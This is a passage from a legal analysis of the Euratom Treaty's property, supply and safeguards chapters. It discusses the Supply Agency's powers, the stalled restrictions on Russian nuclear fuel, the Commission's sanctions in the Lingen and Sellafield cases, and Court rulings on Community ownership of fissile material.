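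Utilities, by contrast, treat fuel as their own. Électricité de France, which operates the French reactors, includes nuclear fuel in its inventories, although Article 86 gives Euratom title to the special fissile material in it. Listed companies in the European Union prepare their consolidated accounts under international standards, which define an asset as an economic resource that the company controls, whoever has legal title. A utility that has paid for its fuel, may burn it when it likes and bears every change in its price clearly controls it. Similarly, an airline that leases aircraft for years must usually show its right to use them as an asset.

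The public-sector standards on which the Union bases its own accounting rules also define assets by control. The Community has little reason to record the fuel as an asset under that test, because it can neither use the fuel nor earn anything from it, and cannot take it back without paying its value. If the Treaty were disregarded, the same test would lead an accountant to treat the utility as the fuel's owner.

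### Honoré's list applied to Articles 87 to 89

Most of Honoré's incidents are easy to assign. Honoré counts using a thing up and selling it together as the right to its capital, but the table again separates them, and it adds a last row for gains and losses. It is uncertain how to assign the liability to have the thing seized for debts, because Honoré assumed that the debtor and the owner would be the same person.

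| Power or burden | Who has it | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Possession | The holder | Article 87, if the material came to the holder properly |
| Use | The holder | Article 87, subject to safeguards and to health and safety rules |
| Management (deciding who uses the thing and how) | The holder, who declares the use | Article 87 |
| Income | The holder, who sells the electricity and pays the Community no rent | Article 87, by implication |
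| Capital: using the thing up | The holder | Article 87 |
| Capital: selling the thing | Not covered; the supply rules apply | Chapter 6 |
| Security against having it taken away | The holder, as against the Community | Articles 87 to 89 contain no power of recall |
| Passing it on | The next proper holder gains the right of use, while title stays with the Community | Articles 86 and 87 |
| Absence of a time limit | Both the Community and the holder | No end date in Article 86 or 87 |
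| Duty not to use the thing harmfully | The holder | Article 87, through the health and safety rules |
| Seizure for debts | Uncertain | Not covered; the Court left the question open in 2015 |
| Return of rights to the owner | The Community, which owes the value of any material it takes back | Article 89(1)(b) and (3) |
| Gains and losses in value | The holder; the Community only for material that it has taken back | Article 89(2) |

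## The Supply Agency's powers over sale and delivery

A utility may use its enriched uranium as fuel whenever it likes, but with minor exceptions it cannot sell any without going through the Euratom Supply Agency. Article 87 does not mention sale. Chapter 6 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community* sets the rules on who may buy, sell and export nuclear material, and divides the power between the Agency, the Commission and the companies that produce the material.

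Chapter 6 makes most sense as a plan for sharing a scarce material. It prohibits practices that would privilege some users, sets a formula for rationing, and allows the Council to rewrite the rules if there is a "general shortage". Uranium has not usually been scarce, and the Agency now uses these powers mainly to influence which countries the material comes from.

### The right of option

Article 57 requires every producer in the Community to offer its ores, source materials and special fissile materials to the Agency "before they are used, transferred or stored". The Agency can take all, part or none of the output. If it takes any, it signs a contract with the producer.

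Under Article 57(1), what the Agency acquires depends on whether the Community already owns the material. Suppose the Agency took 100 tonnes of natural uranium from a mining company and 10 tonnes of enriched uranium from an enrichment company. The mining company would sell the Agency ownership of the natural uranium. The enrichment company could transfer only its right to use and consume the enriched uranium, because the Community would already own it.

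The difference would matter little to the two companies, because each would give up its material in return for payment and have no say over where it went next. The Agency could pass either batch to a utility.

Article 59 still restricts a producer whose output the Agency declines. The producer may process the material, or pay another company to do so, but must then offer the Agency the product. A mining company, for example, would have to make a second offer once it had refined its ore. The producer needs a Commission decision to sell its output outside the Community, and it may not offer foreign buyers better terms than it offered the Agency.

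The Agency exercises its option on enriched uranium and plutonium to supply users in the Community, to build up its own store or to export. Article 62 gives the producer a right to keep material for itself and for connected companies, but only as much as they need, and the connection must not limit production or create improper inequalities between users. Suppose a company separates 5 tonnes of plutonium in a year, uses 3 in its own reactors and supplies 1 to a connected company. It can keep the remaining tonne only if the Agency authorises it to store the material. Article 62 does not specify when the Agency should agree, so on paper the Agency has wide discretion over private stockpiles of plutonium.

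Since the Agency has never used its option to acquire material for distribution, its influence comes from its second power, over contracts.

### The exclusive right to conclude contracts

The right of option covers only what producers in the Community make, and utilities buy most of their natural uranium from elsewhere. Article 52 also gives the Agency the exclusive right to conclude contracts to supply ores, source materials or special fissile materials "coming from inside the Community or from outside". Article 64 confirms that, for imports, this right applies to any contract whose "principal aim" is supply.

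Article 60 describes how the drafters expected this to work. Users tell the Agency what they need, including quantity, place of origin, intended use and price. The *Rules of the Supply Agency of the European Atomic Energy Community* (1960) called for much the same details and specified that the price terms were not binding. Producers tell the Agency what they can offer, and their contracts may not run for more than ten years without the Commission's agreement. The Agency then informs all users of the offers, collects orders by a deadline and announces the terms on which it can meet them.

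If orders exceed an offer, each user gets the same proportion of what it asked for. Three utilities that ordered 400, 300 and 100 tonnes from an offer of 600 tonnes would receive 300, 225 and 75. Supply and demand set the price, though the Council can fix prices by unanimous vote. The Commission can also reset a price that gives some users a privileged position.

The Agency can influence who receives material, but it has much less discretion than an owner choosing its customers. Under Article 61 it must meet all orders "unless prevented from so doing by legal or material obstacles". Article 52 forbids it to discriminate between users because of their intended use, unless that use is unlawful or breaches a condition that a foreign supplier has set. Every order must state the intended use, but the Agency cannot put a power station ahead of a research reactor on the grounds that electricity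 matters more.

Article 66 allows users to buy directly from foreign suppliers for a year if the Commission finds that the Agency cannot deliver within a reasonable time, or can do so only at excessively high prices. The Commission can extend this period. Users must show the Commission the contracts they propose, and it has a month to object.

### How utilities and the Agency make contracts

In practice, a utility negotiates the price, quantity and delivery dates with a supplier and sends the contract to the Agency, which co-signs it or refuses. The Agency does not collect orders and match them with offers, nor does it pay for the uranium or take delivery. But under Article 52, the utility and the supplier cannot conclude the contract without the Agency's signature.

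The Euratom Supply Agency kept its 1960 Rules, amended in 1975, until it adopted new ones in 2021. The Agency's *Annual Report 2024* (2025) records 259 transactions in 2024, 17 per cent more than the year before. The total includes amendments and notifications as well as new contracts.

If a utility sends out its own uranium for a service such as enrichment, conversion or fuel fabrication and gets it back, Article 75 exempts the arrangement from Chapter 6, so the parties do not need the Agency's signature. They must still notify the Agency, which checks and acknowledges the notification, according to World Nuclear News' *Euratom Supply Agency marks diamond anniversary*.

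The Euratom Supply Agency signs contracts that others have negotiated, but companies know it can refuse, so it can ask for changes before it signs. The Agency reported that in 2024 it had to negotiate specific conditions in more contracts than before, because it was looking closely at supplies whose origin made them vulnerable to geopolitical risk. The Agency may be overstating its influence in this account, but the explanation is plausible. A utility that needs fuel on a fixed date has good reason to accept a shorter contract or a second supplier if that gets the signature sooner.

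The Treaty is unclear on whether the Agency may refuse a contract because too much of the uranium comes from one country. Article 65 allows it to decide the geographical origin of supplies, but only if the user gets conditions at least as favourable as those in its order, which doesn't help when the uranium the Agency distrusts is also the cheapest. The better basis for a refusal is the exception for "legal obstacles" in Article 61, together with the Community's task of ensuring regular supply. A utility that depends on one foreign supplier may get cheap fuel for years and then none, and a supply policy that could not account for this risk would be of little use.

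The Commission can overrule the Agency. Under Article 53, the parties can refer any of the Agency's acts to the Commission, including an implied refusal, and the Commission must decide within a month. The Commission also has a veto, so in practice it decides any politically important contract.

### The French argument that Chapter 6 had lapsed

Article 76 provides that seven years after 1 January 1958 the Council "may confirm" the provisions of Chapter 6 "in their entirety". If the Council did not confirm them, it was to adopt new ones by unanimous vote. When the date came, the Council neither confirmed nor replaced them.

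France argued that the chapter had therefore lapsed and that French bodies could make contracts without the Agency. The Commission sued, and the Court of Justice ruled against France in December 1971 (*Commission v France*, 7/71), holding that the old provisions remained in force until the Council replaced them. The Court reasoned that the member states had created a Community of unlimited duration and given it real powers, which they could take back only if the Treaty expressly allowed it.

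France's reading had some basis, since a clause that provides for the Council to confirm a set of rules suggests that something should happen if it does not. But under Article 76, what should happen is that the Council adopts new rules. On the French view, there would have been no supply rules until the governments agreed unanimously on replacements, and any government that preferred to have none could have blocked agreement indefinitely. The Court's reading avoids this, but it has a drawback. The drafters meant the chapter to be reviewed after seven years, and the same rules still apply more than sixty years after that date because changing them requires unanimity.

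The case also shows that the supply rules have little to do with ownership. Chapter 8 has no review date, so if France had won, the Community would still have owned all the enriched uranium and plutonium under safeguards. But the Agency would have lost its right of option and its exclusive right to conclude contracts. A French utility could then have sold its fuel to a German one without asking the Agency. The Community would have owned the fuel before and after the sale, but its title would not have given it a say in the sale.

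### The same powers over uranium the Community does not own

The Agency has nearly the same powers over natural uranium as over enriched uranium and plutonium.

| Power | Natural uranium | Enriched uranium and plutonium |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | Whoever national law recognises | The Community |
| Right of option on what producers make (Article 57) | Yes; the Agency becomes the owner | Yes; the Agency acquires the right to use and consume |
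| Exclusive right to conclude supply contracts (Article 52) | Yes | Yes |
| What producers may do without selling to the Agency (Articles 59 and 62) | Process the material, then offer the product | Use it for their own needs, pass it to connected companies, or store it with the Agency's authorisation |
| Export (Articles 59 and 62) | By the producer, with the Commission's authorisation | Only through the Agency, with the Commission's authorisation |
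| Foreign agreements that include deliveries (Article 73) | The Commission must consent first | The Commission must consent first |

The Agency has the right of option and the exclusive right to contract both for materials the Community owns and for materials it does not, so these powers do not come from ownership. The Treaty confers them directly, and would do so on the same terms without Article 86.

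Exports are the only row where the Community's own material is clearly treated more strictly. For both kinds of material, the Commission may not authorise a sale if the buyers fail to satisfy it that the Community's general interests are safe, or if the terms conflict with the Treaty's objectives. For special fissile materials, the Agency must also handle the export itself. The Community's title might explain this, since an owner would expect its own agent to handle a sale abroad. But enriched uranium and plutonium are also the materials closest to use in a bomb, which would justify tighter control whoever owned them. Article 59 does not mention ownership, and the drafters could have applied the same rule to natural uranium by adding a few words.

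The Agency's legal claims do not depend on title, since a mining company must offer the Agency ore that the company itself owns. Title may have made those claims easier to justify in the negotiations of the 1950s, because an owner does not have to explain why it wants a say in where its property goes.

Article 73 covers agreements in which nuclear material is only part of what is supplied. If a utility orders a reactor from a foreign manufacturer and the price includes the first load of fuel, supplying fuel may not be the contract's principal aim, so Article 64 might not apply. Article 73 requires the Commission's consent to the delivery of the fuel before the parties conclude or renew the agreement. It applies to agreements made by governments as well as by companies, but the Commission's consent concerns only the fuel, and other rules govern the rest of the agreement. The Court of Justice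 interpreted the article in a 2006 case about Brazilian uranium.

These provisions limit the holder's power to dispose of material. The holder can pass material to connected companies, choose a buyer and negotiate the price, but it needs the Agency's signature to complete an ordinary sale. Chapter 7 contains the separate power to take material away from a holder that breaks the safeguards rules.

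### The plan to restrict Russian contracts

Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the European Union has banned or restricted most Russian energy, but not nuclear fuel. The European Commission reported that seven member states imported enriched uranium or uranium services from Russia in 2024. Russia's state nuclear company, Rosatom, has about 44 per cent of the world's enrichment capacity, according to industry figures that the Euratom Supply Agency reproduced.

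Deliveries of Russian enrichment rose from 2.45 million separative work units in 2024 to 2.735 million in 2025, according to Agency figures reported by S&P Global. A separative work unit is the standard measure of the effort that goes into enrichment. Russia's share nevertheless fell from 23.6 to 22.6 per cent, because total deliveries grew faster, from about 10.4 to 12.1 million units. Russia also delivered 2,346 tonnes of natural uranium in 2025, according to World Nuclear News' *US, EU bodies report on nuclear fuel market situation*.

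On 6 May 2025 the Commission adopted a roadmap for ending Russian energy imports, with two measures for the nuclear sector. One was a trade measure against Russian enriched uranium. The other would have restricted new Agency-co-signed contracts with Russian suppliers for natural uranium, enriched uranium and other nuclear materials "as of a certain date", according to World Nuclear News' *EU seeks to end all energy imports from Russia*.

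The second measure would have been simple to administer because every supply contract already needs the Agency's signature, so the Agency would only have had to stop signing. Customs officers would not have had to trace the origin of uranium that had passed through plants in several countries, at least for contracts made directly with Russian companies.

The Commission would still need a legal instrument, such as a directive to the Agency under Article 53, which does not require a vote by the member governments. But a directive cannot override the Treaty, so the Agency would still have to justify each refusal by showing a legal obstacle under Article 61. A utility that could not find a substitute at a reasonable price could also ask under Article 66 for permission to buy directly, and the Commission would have to explain why buying from Russia was contrary to the Treaty's objectives.

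Alternatively, the Council could amend Chapter 6 under Article 76. That would be legally safer, but it requires unanimity, and Hungary's foreign minister, Péter Szijjártó, said in response to the roadmap that his country opposed the Commission's proposal. The trade measure would use the European Union's own foreign trade powers, which the Council normally exercises by qualified majority, so one government could not block it.

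The trade measure would also be harder to avoid. A utility could buy natural uranium from Canada, send it to Russia for enrichment and take back the product. Article 75 exempts that arrangement from the Agency's exclusive right. The Commission could block it only if it considered that the work could not be done efficiently, safely and without loss of material, and a Russian plant may well meet all three conditions. If the Agency refused only supply contracts, Russian companies could keep selling enrichment as a service, the part of the trade where Europe depends on them most.

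Neither measure would use the Community's title. When Rosatom delivers enriched uranium to a European power station, the Community automatically becomes its owner, but that doesn't entitle the Community to refuse the shipment. The plan to restrict contracts would also have covered natural uranium, which the Community would not own.

The Commission had promised both measures for June 2025, but it put gas first. Its energy commissioner, Dan Jørgensen, told journalists that the nuclear measures would "also come", according to Nuclear Engineering International. The legislative proposal of 17 June left out nuclear fuel, and a senior official said the Commission would deal with it separately (Euronews, 2025). In July the uranium proposal was complete, but the Commission was holding it back until September for political reasons, according to Rinaldi (2025), in *EU to present plan to phase out Russian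 nuclear imports in September*. The Commission did not present it in September either.

By November 2025 the Commission was aiming to end the dependence by the early 2030s, according to Europe.Table's *Russian uranium* (2025). The Council gave final approval to the gas ban on 26 January 2026. A Commission spokeswoman, Anna-Kaisa Itkonen, then said that a ban on nuclear products was more complicated to prepare and that she had no specific deadline, according to *EU prepares ban on Russian nuclear products* by the Ukrainian news agency UNN.

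The delay has practical as well as political causes. The Euratom Supply Agency judged that Western countries would not have enough enrichment capacity without Russia, and that replacing it could take several years. Some Russian-designed reactors also need fuel assemblies of a particular shape, which Western manufacturers have only recently begun to supply. In 2024 the American company Westinghouse provided fuel for one such reactor in Finland and another in Bulgaria. The Agency can refuse to sign a contract with Rosatom, but it cannot make anyone build an enrichment plant.

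A restriction on new contracts would take effect slowly, because utilities could keep receiving fuel under existing ones. The Agency expects existing contracts to cover a noticeably smaller share of future needs after 2028. A ban on new contracts would therefore matter most from about then, which fits the Commission's target of the early 2030s. Until a ban takes effect, utilities could sign long contracts that would outlast that target, unless the Agency persuades them not to.

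In August 2026 neither measure existed. De Briant (2026), in *Russia's nuclear industry remains the EU's sanctions exception*, wrote that the proposals had "never materialized", and the Commission does not appear to have published one since. On 24 November Ukraine's sanctions commissioner, Vladyslav Vlasiuk, was still urging the EU to act against Rosatom, according to Euronews' *Ukraine's sanctions envoy urges EU to target Rosatom and alumina sales* (2026). For now, the Agency decides on each Russian contract individually, under the same articles it applies to uranium from Canada.

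## Inspection, sanctions and the power to take material away

The Supply Agency can refuse to sign a contract for new fuel, but it has no say over fuel that a utility already holds. The Commission has that power under Chapter 7 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community*. Its inspectors track nuclear material through the Community's civil plants, and it can punish a company that breaks the rules, if necessary by taking the material away. This power does not seem to depend on ownership, since Chapter 7 never mentions ownership and nearly all of it also applies to natural uranium, which the Community does not own.

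### Declaring a plant before it opens

Article 78 requires anyone who sets up or operates a nuclear plant to declare its "basic technical characteristics" to the Commission, as far as safeguards require. The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (Euratom) 2025/974 on the application of Euratom safeguards* (2025) sets out the detailed rules and replaced a 2005 regulation on 6 July 2025. An evaluation had found that the old rules were becoming less effective, mostly because technology had advanced, according to the European Commission (2025). Many of the old annexes, including the main accounting forms, still apply until 16 October 2028, according to Lithuania's nuclear regulator, VATESI.

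A company planning a reactor or an enrichment plant must send a preliminary declaration as soon as it has settled the main features of the design, and a complete one at least 200 days before the first nuclear material arrives. The preliminary declaration lets inspectors ask for measuring points and camera positions while the plant is still being designed. If a later change to the layout would affect access to the material, the operator must declare it at least 20 days before work starts.

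The Commission then issues a decision for each large installation, after consulting the operator and the government. It divides the plant into "material balance areas", chooses the points where staff must measure material going in and out, and sets how often they must take inventory. The decision also covers sampling and surveillance.

In most cases the operator declares its plans and the Commission cannot approve or reject them. The exception is reprocessing, where Article 78 requires the Commission to approve the techniques for chemically processing irradiated material. This approval extends only as far as safeguards require, so the Commission could not reject a process as too expensive.

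### Accounting for the material

Article 79 requires operators to keep records that allow inspectors to account for ores, source materials and special fissile materials. For example, suppose a fuel factory measures its stock at 10,000 kilograms of uranium, then receives 40,000 and ships 39,000 over the following year. Its books should show 11,000. If staff then measure 10,990, the 10-kilogram difference is called "material unaccounted for".

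Some difference between recorded and measured stock is normal, because scales and samples are imprecise and powder sticks to equipment. Inspectors have to judge whether measurement error can explain it. They can see changes before the annual stocktaking because operators must normally report every movement of material within 15 days of the end of the month. Operators must also keep the records for at least five years after the material has left.

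The rules weigh materials by their usefulness for weapons, using a unit called the effective kilogram. For plutonium it is the ordinary weight. For uranium at 1 per cent enrichment or above, it is

effective kilograms = weight in kilograms × (enrichment)²,

with enrichment written as a fraction, so that 4 per cent is 0.04. Natural and depleted uranium have fixed, very small multipliers.

| Material | Weight that equals one effective kilogram |
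|---|---|
| Plutonium | 1 kg |
| Uranium at 90 per cent | 1.2 kg |
| Uranium at 20 per cent | 25 kg |
| Uranium at 4 per cent | 625 kg |
| Natural uranium | 10,000 kg |
| Depleted uranium at 0.25 per cent | 20,000 kg |

Places that hold no more than one effective kilogram have lighter duties. The accounts also separate uranium enriched to less than 20 per cent from uranium enriched to 20 per cent or more.

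None of this depends on who owns the material. A company that owns its natural uranium outright keeps the same kind of records as a utility that holds enriched uranium owned by the Community. The duties vary with the quantity and danger of the material.

### Access for inspectors

The Commission recruits the inspectors itself. It must consult a member state before an inspector's first assignment there, but that covers all of the inspector's later visits. Under Article 81 inspectors have access "at all times" to all places and data, and to everyone who deals with the material, to the extent that safeguards require. A government can insist on sending its own officials along, provided they don't delay the inspection.

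If someone refuses entry, the Commission applies to the President of the Court of Justice, who must decide within three days. If delay would be dangerous, the Commission can order the inspection first and seek the President's approval afterwards. The national authorities must then ensure that the inspectors can enter, since the Commission has no police force.

Inspectors report infringements to the Commission. Under Article 82, the Commission can issue a directive telling the member state to end the infringement by a set date. If the state fails to do so, the Commission can go directly to the Court, without the exchange of letters that normally comes before a case against a government. Under Article 83, the Commission can also punish the company.

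### Four sanctions

Article 83 lists the sanctions in order of severity. The Commission can issue a warning, withdraw special benefits such as financial or technical assistance, place the company under the administration of an outside person or board for up to four months, or order the "total or partial withdrawal of source materials or special fissile materials".

The list of sanctions does not include fines, the usual penalty in European competition law. Withdrawing special benefits has no effect on a company that receives none, so for many companies the next step after a warning is administration. Administration requires the cooperation of the state with jurisdiction over the company, because the Commission and that state must agree on the administrator.

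The last sanction covers source materials as well as special fissile materials, so the Commission can take away natural uranium that belongs to a mining company or a utility. The power to withdraw material therefore cannot be an owner's right to recover its property. If it were, the drafters would have limited it to special fissile materials, as they limited Article 86.

Title might even reduce the company's loss when material is withdrawn. Article 83 does not specify whether a company that surrenders material as a punishment receives the credit that Article 89 gives for returned material. If it does, a utility that lost €40 million of enriched uranium could claim that sum back, but a company that lost natural uranium could not, because the Article 89 account covers only special fissile materials. Article 83 is probably better read as giving no credit, since the drafters can hardly have meant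 the harshest sanction to work as a compulsory purchase.

There are also practical obstacles to taking material away. A decision requiring a company to surrender material is enforceable in the national courts, but an appeal by the company suspends the sanction unless the Court orders otherwise. The Commission would also need a licensed place to store the material, such as a vault for plutonium, which ownership does not provide.

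### The forgotten pallet at Lingen

In 1990 the European Commission placed Advanced Nuclear Fuels, a German fuel manufacturer, under administration. The company's factory at Lingen, in Lower Saxony, regularly received uranium from its American parent company in Richland, Washington, and returned the empty containers. The *Commission Decision of 1 August 1990* (1990) describes how some containers were sent back full.

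On 8 May 1990 staff took a pallet out of storage to remove one box of uranium pellets. Afterwards they put the pallet outside by mistake, near the area for empty containers, and forgot about it. Three boxes were still on it, weighing about 147 kilograms in all. One contained uranium oxide enriched to 2.7 per cent, and two contained uranium enriched to 3.95 per cent.

Three days later another employee was preparing 72 empty containers for Richland and loaded the pallet along with them. He assumed that the labels warning of radioactive material were out of date and replaced them with labels marking the containers as empty. An ordinary haulage company drove them to Luxembourg airport, and a cargo plane took them to Seattle. They reached Richland on 15 May, where a routine radiation check revealed the uranium. The seals showed that nobody had removed any. Lingen, which had not noticed the loss,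 told the Commission's safeguards staff the next day and the Supply Agency the day after.

The Commission found that the company had failed to record the change in its stock, keep proper operating records and give notice of an export. The last finding depended on the individual safeguards decision for the Lingen factory, which required notice of smaller exports than the general rules did. The general rules required notice only above one effective kilogram, and the shipment was about 0.19 effective kilograms under the current formula.

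The Commission accepted that the export was an accident. The latest full stocktaking had differed from the books by only about 0.1 per cent of the stock. But the Commission considered the negligence too serious for a warning, and stressed that someone could "very easily" enrich the uranium further to a level of strategic value. That was an exaggeration, because further enrichment would require an enrichment plant, and the boxes held only about 5 kilograms of uranium-235. The IAEA uses 75 kilograms, in low-enriched uranium, as the amount from which someone might make a bomb. The better argument for going beyond a warning was that the factory had lost track of nuclear material and learned of the loss from someone else.

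With the German government's agreement, the European Commission (1990) appointed Etienne Van der Stricht as administrator, with Pierre Bodry and Albano Moncada as deputies, from 21 August to 21 December 1990. They could give any instruction to managers and staff, see all documents and bring in outside help, but only to check and amend the company's internal safeguards rules and supervise their application. The managers continued to run the rest of the business.

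The company sued on 6 October. The European Court of Justice's *Order of the Court* (1990) records its arguments that it had received more than 350 consignments from Richland since 1979 without a similar error, that it had tightened its procedures after a visit from the Lower Saxony environment ministry, and that the Commission could have sent inspectors instead. The appeal suspended the sanction, so in November the Commission asked the Court to enforce it immediately. The company did not object to the administration running its full term, and the judges granted the request on 7 December, two weeks before that term was due to end. The final judgment, *Advanced Nuclear Fuels GmbH v Commission of the European Communities* (1993), came on 21 January 1993, more than two years after the administration had ended.

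### The warning to Sellafield

Sellafield, on the coast of north-west England, was for decades the centre of British reprocessing and plutonium storage. Grunwald, who had represented the Commission in the Lingen case, describes a dispute over the site in his 2010 article. In 2004 the Commission sent the United Kingdom a directive under Article 82 because of persistent breaches of Chapter 7 there. Britain did not comply, and that September the Commission announced that it would take the case to the Court. By 2010 it still had not done so.

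The Commission also issued a warning, the mildest of the four sanctions, to the operator, British Nuclear Group Sellafield, on 15 February 2006. It required the company to take effective corrective measures and threatened further legal steps if it did not. The company challenged the warning in April 2006, and the court removed the case from its register in November 2009.

The seriousness of the breaches does not easily explain the difference between the two punishments. The Commission imposed administration at Lingen after a single accident, ruling out a warning as too lenient, but issued only a warning at Sellafield for breaches that had continued for years. One likely reason is that the Commission needed the host government to agree on an administrator. Germany did so within two weeks, but the British government owned Sellafield's operator and was itself ignoring a directive about the site.

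The Community had title to the civil plutonium at Sellafield, except for material held there for foreign customers. This title did not make Britain comply in 2004, and Grunwald mentions only Articles 82 and 83 as the basis for the Commission's measures.

### Surplus material and Article 80

Article 80 comes closest to giving the Community an owner's power to decide where its property is kept. It lets the Commission require a company to deposit surplus special fissile material that was recovered or obtained as a by-product and is neither in use nor ready for use. The material must go to the Agency or to another store that the Commission supervises or could supervise. A reprocessing company with 10 tonnes of separated plutonium and orders for 7 could have to deposit the other 3.

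This is the one power in Chapter 7 that applies only to materials the Community can own, yet it gives the Commission little that an owner would want. The Agency or other store must return the material "forthwith" when the company asks for it, and the company doesn't have to show that it has found a use for it. The power therefore doesn't let the Commission control how companies use the material.

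The first half of the power may be weak as well. Inspectors already have access to every civil plutonium store in the Community, so a company could argue that its own store is one the Commission "can" supervise and that it has nothing to move. The Commission would presumably reply that Article 80 lets it choose the store. That is the more sensible reading, because otherwise a company could meet its duty to deposit material by doing nothing. If the Commission chose the Agency as the store, the Agency would have to rent space, since its assets at the end of 2019 were mostly cash.

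Article 80 closely resembles a provision in the IAEA's Statute, which governments adopted in October 1956, while the Six were still negotiating the Euratom Treaty. The Statute provides for surplus by-product material to be deposited with the IAEA to prevent stockpiling, and returned promptly on request. It also provides for the IAEA to approve reprocessing methods and send inspectors with access "at all times to all places and data". These rules applied to projects that the IAEA assisted or that states placed under its supervision, and did not depend on the IAEA owning the material.

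### Whether title gives the Commission a stronger claim

Title may still help the Commission a little. Taking enriched uranium might be easier to defend than taking natural uranium, because the Commission would be recovering the Community's property and could deny that it was expropriating anyone. But a utility pays for its fuel and has an unlimited right to burn it, so losing the fuel does it the same harm whoever has title. Article 83 requires a legal procedure to protect such interests.

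Title could matter more abroad. Inspectors have no power there, but in Mathijsen's view the Community could reclaim its material as owner. A foreign court would first have to recognise that title. The accident at Lingen was nearly a test of this, because 147 kilograms of enriched uranium that had belonged to the Community were in Washington State without export authorisation. The European Commission did not claim them back or mention Article 86 in its decision. When it explained why the breach was serious, it cited Article 2(e), on preventing diversion, but not Article 2(f), on exercising the right of ownership. The Court's order of December 1990 does not mention ownership either.

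But the uranium had gone to a parent company that reported it at once, so the Commission had no reason to sue anyone. Against a thief or a hostile buyer, a property claim might be one of the few remedies left.

Lingen and Sellafield are only two cases, but in both a company had mishandled material that the Community owned, so we would expect the Commission to mention ownership if it helped with enforcement. In the 2015 dispute over the German fuel tax, a utility relied on Article 86 to try to avoid paying.

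The IAEA's experience counts against the political version of the argument, that governments will tolerate inspectors more readily if the material isn't theirs. All 26 member states without nuclear weapons accept IAEA safeguards on the same uranium and plutonium, under an agreement in force since 1977, although the IAEA has no title to the material. France has accepted them under a separate agreement since 1981, with special procedures for plants and material that might serve its defence programme.

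In Britain, ownership seems to have made politicians more suspicious of Brussels. After the Court ruled in 1978 on an international convention to protect nuclear material, the Labour MP Frank Hooley told the Commons that the ruling called ownership of the material into question and would apparently transfer the policing of nuclear installations to Brussels. Tony Benn, the energy secretary, replied that the immediate effect was narrower, but that interference with member states' responsibility for the safety or ownership of certain nuclear materials "would be very serious indeed", according to Hansard's *Euratom Treaty*. Unless he meant only military material, the change in ownership he warned against had already happened when Britain joined the Community in 1973.

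## What kind of ownership this is: the Court's rulings and the competing theories

The Commission did not rely on the Community's title at Lingen or Sellafield, so neither case settled what sort of right it is. The Court of Justice had already considered the property chapter in 1978, when it decided who could sign a treaty on protecting nuclear material from theft. In 2004 a German court asked the Court of Justice directly how the Community's title relates to private ownership, but never got an answer.

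### Ruling 1/78

In the late 1970s governments were negotiating a convention under the IAEA on the physical protection of nuclear material. Physical protection means fences, guards and escorts for shipments. The draft also covered recovering stolen material and prosecuting or extraditing the thieves. Euratom has inspectors who check a factory's books but no guards, so these tasks looked like police work for the member states.

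Article 103 of the Euratom Treaty requires a member state to show the Commission any draft agreement with a foreign state or international organisation that touches on the Treaty's subjects. If the Commission objects, the state must satisfy it or apply to the Court for an urgent ruling. Belgium applied on 7 June 1978, according to *Nolēmums 1/78* (1978), a Latvian state translation of the European Court of Justice's ruling. The main issue was whether the member states could join the draft convention on physical protection without the Community. The abstract of the English report, the Court's *Draft Convention of the International Atomic Energy Agency on the Physical Protection* (1978), describes the issue more generally, as whether a Community that can legislate on a subject internally can also make treaties about it.

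The judges ruled on 14 November that the member states could join only if the Community also joined, to the extent of its own powers. Because the states had transferred some of their powers to the Community, they could no longer accept international obligations, alone or together, that dictated how the Community used those powers. The states kept their powers over prosecution and extradition.

The judges examined several chapters of the Treaty to establish the Community's powers. They read the safeguards chapter broadly, so that "diversion" covered theft by an outsider as well as a lawful user secretly changing its planned use of the material. On property, they distinguished the Community's ownership from the holder's right to use and consume the material, and reasoned that the Community remains the owner whatever the holder does with the material. This ownership was relevant to the convention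 because an owner has an interest in protecting its property from theft.

The ruling is good authority for taking the Community's title seriously, but the judges would probably have reached the same result without Chapter 8. If diversion includes theft, the safeguards chapter alone gives the Community a role in physical protection, for natural uranium as well as enriched. Since the dispute was about who could sign a treaty, the judges did not have to decide what the Community, as owner of the material, could order a holder to do.

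### Questions in the House of Commons

In Britain the ruling alarmed several Labour members of Parliament, who thought it had changed who owned and guarded the country's nuclear fuel. David Stoddart told the Commons that it had serious implications for "the ownership and control of our nuclear energy". Tony Benn, the energy secretary, worried that someone might interpret the Treaty to mean that all special fissile materials belonged to "the Euratom Agency", according to Hansard. Under the first sentence of Article 86, they do belong to the Community, though not to its Supply Agency. Benn also said he had told Guido Brunner, the European commissioner for energy, that some of his interpretations of the supply chapter were "wholly unrealistic".

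Stoddart followed up with a written question asking what the government would change in the ownership of fissile materials in Britain, their supply and disposal, their movement, the defence of nuclear sites, and agreements with other countries. The government replied that the decision concerned participation in a proposed convention, and that its wider consequences might not become clear for some time (Hansard 1978). A Foreign Office minister, asked about the Non-Proliferation Treaty, answered that the convention would deal with an area the treaty did not cover (Hansard 1978).

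Benn was more specific in January 1979. He accepted that the Community had to be associated with the member states in joining the convention, but insisted that the British government had "a clear responsibility" to protect nuclear materials in the United Kingdom (Hansard, 1979). He added that nobody had suggested amending the safeguards regulation because of the ruling. In July, David Howell, energy secretary in the new Conservative government, said the government was still considering the matter (Hansard, 1979).

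None of these answers identified a change in who owned or guarded British fuel, and there was none. The ruling did affect the text of the convention. The European Commission (1979) reported that negotiators agreed in October 1979, "after extensive bargaining", to open it to regional organisations of sovereign states, provided the organisations had the necessary powers. On signing, such an organisation had only to indicate which articles did not apply to it. The Community became a party in 1991.

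### Brazilian uranium and a bankrupt trader

The other major case on the property chapter began as a commercial dispute. Industrias Nucleares do Brasil (INB), Brazil's state nuclear fuel company, had uranium enriched in the Community and stored in Germany. It then made the uranium available to Nuexco, a trading business with American and Swiss companies. Nuexco used it as security and went bankrupt. INB and the German company Siemens then litigated against the Swiss bank UBS and, in a parallel case, the American utility Texas Utilities Electric Corporation.

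In a bankruptcy, someone who owns goods can recover much more than someone who only has a claim to them. If the uranium was worth €10 million and the bankrupt company could pay its creditors 20 cents in the euro, an owner could take the uranium back and lose nothing. A creditor with only a contractual claim to the return of some uranium would receive €2 million.

The type of contract therefore mattered. Nuclear Engineering International put "leasing" in quotation marks, for good reason. Someone who leases out a machine remains its owner and expects the same machine back, whereas someone who lends uranium usually expects to get back only the same quantity and quality, as with a loan of grain or money. Under German law, the borrower in such a loan becomes the owner. If INB had made a loan of that kind, Nuexco might have had title to the uranium and been able to give the bank valid security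 over it.

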